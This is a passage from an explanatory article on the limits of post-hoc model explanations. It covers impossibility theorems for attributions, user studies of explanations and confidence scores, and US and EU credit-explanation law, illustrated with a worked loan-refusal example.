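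Shapley values might seem safer, because they depend on the model's behaviour for many cases. A's values add up to 0.55, so anyone who also knows the score of 0.9 can work out that the average score is 0.35. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that marginal Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Apart from the average, these values depend only on cases that share at least one input value with A. When all inputs are continuous, random cases almost never do. A deep tree can therefore give every sampled case its own tiny leaf and use the rest of the space to produce the required Shapley values. Limiting the tree's depth removes this freedom, because a tree with few leaves can't always do both. (The theorem doesn't cover the loan data as they stand, since half of the applicants share A's missed payment.)

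Correlated inputs cause another loss of information, because marginal Shapley values depend partly on the model's scores for impossible combinations of inputs. Those scores can change without affecting any real applicant.

Explanations that hold throughout a region are informative even for very large sets of functions. One example is an anchor that is right for every case it covers. Another is a strong counterfactual, the nearest altered case that gets a different decision. If the lender tells B that the nearest approval is at a utilisation just under 0.5, B learns that nobody with a missed payment and a utilisation between 0.5 and 0.7 gets a loan, since any approval there would have been nearer. Practical software usually finds only a weak counterfactual, which is some nearby case with a different decision. It doesn't rule out a different decision for nearer cases.

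| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slopes and curvature |
| Marginal Shapley values | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
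| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The monotonicity guarantee is one of the explanations that cover a region of inputs, because if the model refuses one applicant, it must also refuse everyone with the same payment record and higher utilisation.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

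Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation carries any information at all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an explanation can answer a specific question, such as whether the model's score rises or falls as an input increases near a given case.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat deciding whether a model is rising or falling as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions and answers "rising" or "falling". They measure the chance of a correct answer for the worst possible rising model and, separately, for the worst possible falling model. A user who ignores the attributions and answers "rising" with probability p scores p on the first measure and 1 − p on the second, which add up to 1. They prove that no way of using the attributions can be shown to beat such guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear.

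A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires. It is linear if, in an additive model, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own term. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

Integrated gradients can explain A's score by comparing A with someone who has also missed a payment but has no card debt. The loan score rises steadily from 0.1 for that person to 0.9 for A, so utilisation gets an attribution of 0.8 and the missed payment, which they share, gets zero. Another model's score might climb to 1.0 at a utilisation of 0.9 and then fall back to 0.9 at full utilisation. The attributions would be the same, because they must add up to the same 0.8, but A's risk score would go up if A paid off a little debt. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that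 raising the input raises the score. An attribution of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect either, as the applicant with a utilisation of exactly 0.5 and a Shapley value of zero showed.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the baseline includes something outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine almost any behaviour near the case with almost any behaviour further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't. A monotonicity constraint on utilisation would also rule out the model whose output climbs and then falls, and would settle the direction of the effect without any attributions.

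Plain gradients give the right direction for very small changes, because they don't depend on a baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model repeatedly. An analyst advising B can run the model at utilisations of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.49 and see where the decision changes.

According to *Regional Explanations*, Shapley values, like LIME, have trouble detecting locally important inputs, even when the inputs are independent and the calculations are exact. The paper proposes dividing the cases into regions where the inputs matter in similar ways and measuring importance within each region. In the loan example, the natural regions are applicants with clean records and applicants with missed payments.

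### How far the theorems apply to trained models

These theorems allow for the worst function in a large set, but training doesn't select for the worst case. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels memorised nearly all of those labels, yet similar networks trained on correct labels learn to recognise new digits. The range of functions a network could compute is therefore a poor guide to the one it learns. A model trained on real loan records probably has no sharp bend exactly at applicant A.

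Common models don't meet the conditions under which Günther and colleagues prove that explanations are informative. The slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so its curvature has no limit. A boosted ensemble of a thousand small trees can be equivalent to one very deep tree. Bilodeau and colleagues found that complete and linear methods can also give wrong answers outside the worst case, both on average over a family of polynomials and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets.

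Günther and colleagues can test whether an explanation carries any information, but they can't yet calculate how much. Limiting curvature to zero leaves only linear models, while removing the limit allows every differentiable function. They don't know which limits in between would make gradients useful in practice. They note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a developer could aim for a model that meets the curvature condition.

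The theorems mean that someone whose only evidence about the model is an explanation can't safely draw conclusions from it about other cases, though they don't prove that any particular explanation is misleading. A developer can gather more evidence by checking the slopes around A, but anyone able to do that could usually query the model directly. A refused applicant can't do either. Günther and colleagues add that collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative, and that these limits apply even when the lender is honest. Providers can also produce explanations that mislead auditors. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) derives bounds on how many queries an auditor needs for basic consistency checks.

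### From the model to the world

Scientists often also want to use an explanation of a model to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that an accurate model and a faithful explanation don't justify this, because neither establishes that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

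The pneumonia model's asthma graph, for instance, accurately described the model but was wrong about medicine. Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, such as that earlier treatment saves pneumonia patients' lives. Doctors would have to test that hypothesis with evidence from outside the model.

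## What users and regulators get from full and partial explanations

Researchers can prove what a careful reader could infer from an explanation, but they need experiments to learn what people do with one. These experiments measure at least three outcomes, and an explanation can produce any one of them without the others. Suppose a loan officer reviews the lender's refusals. An explanation might help the officer predict the model's score for the next applicant. It might help the officer make better decisions, for example by overruling the model when it is wrong. Or it might just make the officer trust the model more.

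*Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can show a fracture and a heart-rate monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither gives the doctor a broad understanding of the patient's health. Chen, Li and colleagues want researchers to test each method on a well-defined use, and to treat it as only a potential tool until they have done so.

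### Predicting a model without correcting it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model had either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all groups for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

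In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model unsurprisingly guessed its predictions significantly better than everybody else, since they could add up $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the eight-input black box. On typical apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model.

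The last apartment, chosen to test whether people would correct a bad prediction, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it far too high because it added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high.

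Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned there was a model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the difference came back, except among those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the distraction theory but doesn't prove it, because an explicit warning would help inattentive people whatever the cause of their inattention.

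Too much detail may also make a model harder to use. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

These experiments tested laypeople with one kind of model on one task. Readable coefficients may still help people find mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trap by reading the model and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised its predicted price. They had time to study the formula and look for cases where it would fail, whereas the participants had to price one apartment after another. Someone auditing a lender's model is more like the researchers, while a loan officer with a queue of applications is more like the participants.

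### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many studies have found that people make more accurate decisions when an AI system explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people were, and more accurate alone than the two together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. When the gap is this large, anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand its advice.

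Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Some participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test, with an AI that was right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

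Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words that LIME had picked out, or phrases that one of the researchers had chosen. Some explanations gave evidence only for the recommended answer, while others also gave evidence for the alternative. For the logic questions, the explanations were short written arguments.

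People judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews correctly when they saw only the recommendation and the confidence score, compared with 82 per cent when they worked alone. When LIME also highlighted words supporting the recommendation, they judged 88 per cent correctly. No explanation, including those written by people, significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people with these explanations did about 5 per cent better than the confidence group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there and learned to rely on it less.

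They also tried a version that argued for the alternative only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations, but they still had to find the right answer, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

The comparison was demanding, partly because Bansal and colleagues had adjusted the confidence scores for the review tasks to match the AI's real error rates, so people already had a good guide to when they should doubt it. For the logic questions, a person also wrote the arguments for wrong answers to sound as good as the correct ones, which an ordinary explanation method wouldn't do. Explanations might be more useful where confidence scores are unreliable, but this experiment gives no evidence that they would be.

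### Clinicians with accurate and biased models

A doctor may be better able than an online worker to notice that a model is relying on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a study published in 2023, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

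Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without help, and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Without help, clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

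| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of elderly patients, so clinicians could in principle have noticed the flaw. But clinicians who saw the maps were still much less accurate than they had been on their own, and not significantly more accurate than with the prediction alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have reversed more than half of the loss in accuracy caused by the biased predictions or made it slightly worse.

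A clinician can't tell from a highlighted rib that the model is using age. To correct for the bias, they would have to notice that the bones were irrelevant to pneumonia, guess what the model was using them to estimate, and then disregard its prediction. With a readable model containing the rule "aged 80 or over, predict pneumonia", they could skip the first two steps, though the experiment didn't test a readable model.

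Other medical studies have found little benefit from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The last gain was not significant, and it could also have come from practice, because the surgeons went through the three stages in order.

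The effect of an explanation may depend on how much the user knows. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study of skin disease by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026. Laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, and clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. The explanations were similar images, heat maps or text from a large language model. Laypeople became more accurate with every type of explanation, largely because they deferred to the AI. The text raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

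People in that study relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion. Together with the third apartment experiment, this suggests that software should ask for the user's own judgement first. That would take time, and neither experiment shows whether busy clinicians would keep giving it serious thought.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is scarcer. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, another review from 2026, examined 20 studies of AI systems for scans at the bedside or in a clinic. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, three used them only during development, and two showed them to users. None of the 20 studies tested whether users understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

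### Trust that does not improve decisions

Asking people whether they trust a model is much easier than finding out whether they trust it at the right times. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box, but only by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and they followed both models equally closely. The difference in confidence didn't recur in the second experiment.

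Bansal and colleagues found a larger gap between opinion and performance. On the logic questions, 63 per cent of people found the AI helpful when it gave reasons for the alternative answer in doubtful cases, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

The review of medical imaging includes a study that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation. Counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change for the model to classify it differently, scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or another attribution method. The participants were not medical experts, so the study doesn't show how the explanations would affect clinicians' diagnoses. In another study, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps as understandable and trustworthy, but this was a survey, so it can't show whether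 their trust was justified. A hospital that chose software by such ratings could pay for explanations that don't improve its diagnoses.

Health agencies nevertheless ask for explanations. In *Assessment of Performance, Interpretability, and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence–Based Health Technologies*, Farah, Murris and colleagues (2023) reviewed seven articles with guidelines from eight countries. The guidelines named interpretability and explainability as criteria alongside performance, but proposed no way to measure them. The French agency, for instance, asks which parameters influence a decision and how the company identified them. A company could answer with an importance ranking, even an unreliable one. Principles that regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published jointly in 2021 place more emphasis on how well people perform together with the AI. A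 test like Jabbour's measures that directly and would have revealed the harm from the biased models.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

Someone who has been refused a loan needs an explanation for a different purpose, since they can't overrule the model. Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation has no exception for models that the lender can't understand.

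Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if the applicant can't tell whether the period was too short. The lender therefore needs a correct list of the main factors in each decision, which a global importance ranking can't provide because it is the same for every applicant.

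Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for people who only just passed. In the loan formula, the inputs interact and don't have points of their own, so the lender would need something like Shapley values to make either comparison. The reasons in B's letter then depend on which average the lender uses.

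Compared with all applicants, B has a larger Shapley value for the missed payment than for utilisation, so the first letter would list the missed payment first. But everyone who only just passes has also missed a payment, and uses slightly less than half of their credit. B's score is about 0.08 higher than theirs, and utilisation accounts for the whole difference. The second letter, which compares B with this group, would therefore list only utilisation. Both letters would describe their comparisons accurately, but only the second would direct B to something B could change.

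### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These decisions have legal or similarly serious effects and are made without real human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

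On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that this person was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

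A lender can therefore publish a model without explaining it. If it sent B the code for a thousand boosted trees, it would be completely open but would probably still fail the Court's test. The loan formula is simple enough to explain in a sentence, but the lender would still have to provide that explanation along with the formula.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if an employee makes the final decision. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness counts as high-risk, except when the purpose is to detect fraud. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

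It is less clear when this right begins. The original date was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date covers listed uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed chapter. Until a court or the legislator settles this, a refused borrower can rely more safely on the GDPR.

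It is also unclear which methods could satisfy Article 86. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine that current local post-hoc explanations would be appropriate, though this is the view of computer scientists, not a legal ruling.

### Three letters to applicant B

Suppose B has a credit limit of $10,000 and owes $6,000, so B's utilisation is 0.6. The lender's knowledge of its own model limits what it can truthfully write about the refusal.

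| What the lender uses | Letter to B |
|---|---|
| Full formula | "You have missed a payment and use 60 per cent of your credit. After a missed payment, we approve only people who use less than half." |
| Monotonicity guarantee | "If nothing else changes, using less of your credit will never raise your risk score." |
| Importance ranking (Shapley values) | "The main factors were, in order, your missed payment and your credit utilisation." |

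With the first letter, B can pay off slightly more than $1,000 and apply again. B can also tell which errors in the record would matter. If the missed payment is a mistake, the correct score is 0.22 and the lender should have approved the loan. If the balance is wrong and B actually owes $5,500, correcting it won't help, because a utilisation of 0.55 still leads to a refusal.

With the first letter, B can also challenge the policy or exploit it. If another bank raised B's limit to $12,500, utilisation would fall to 0.48 and B would qualify without repaying anything. A lender might therefore want to keep the formula secret, but this is also a reason to ask whether utilisation is a good measure of the risk.

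The second letter gives no reason for the refusal. Its statement was true before B applied and is true of every other applicant, so it wouldn't satisfy Regulation B on its own. It gives B a reason to pay off debt but no target amount, so B might pay $500, reach a score of 0.54, and be refused again.

The third letter is probably the closest to what American lenders already send, and it may well satisfy Regulation B. It tells B which entries to check, which is useful if the missed payment is a mistake. If it isn't, the letter could discourage B, who might wait years for it to drop off the record when $1,000 would have been enough. The letter also doesn't say that utilisation was too high, though most borrowers would guess that.

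Of these three letters, only the one based on the full formula reveals the cut-off of 0.5. A lender with a black box could still find the cut-off by querying the model, and then write "we would have approved you at 49 per cent". This is a counterfactual explanation, and Chen, Li and colleagues give the example of a lending tool that finds low-cost changes that would get a refused applicant a loan. A counterfactual explanation resembles what the Court of Justice suggested, and it keeps the formula secret.

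The monotonicity guarantee makes this advice safer, because B can pay off more than necessary and still qualify. Such constraints reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the credit datasets that Koklev tested, so many lenders could improve on a list of factors by combining this advice with the constraints, without losing much accuracy.

B would still know less than someone with the formula. The counterfactual doesn't show what would happen with a clean record unless the lender tests that too, and it doesn't show a regulator how the lender treats other applicants. Both the counterfactual and the letter based on the full formula describe the current model, so the cut-off could move if the lender retrains the model before B has paid off the $1,000.
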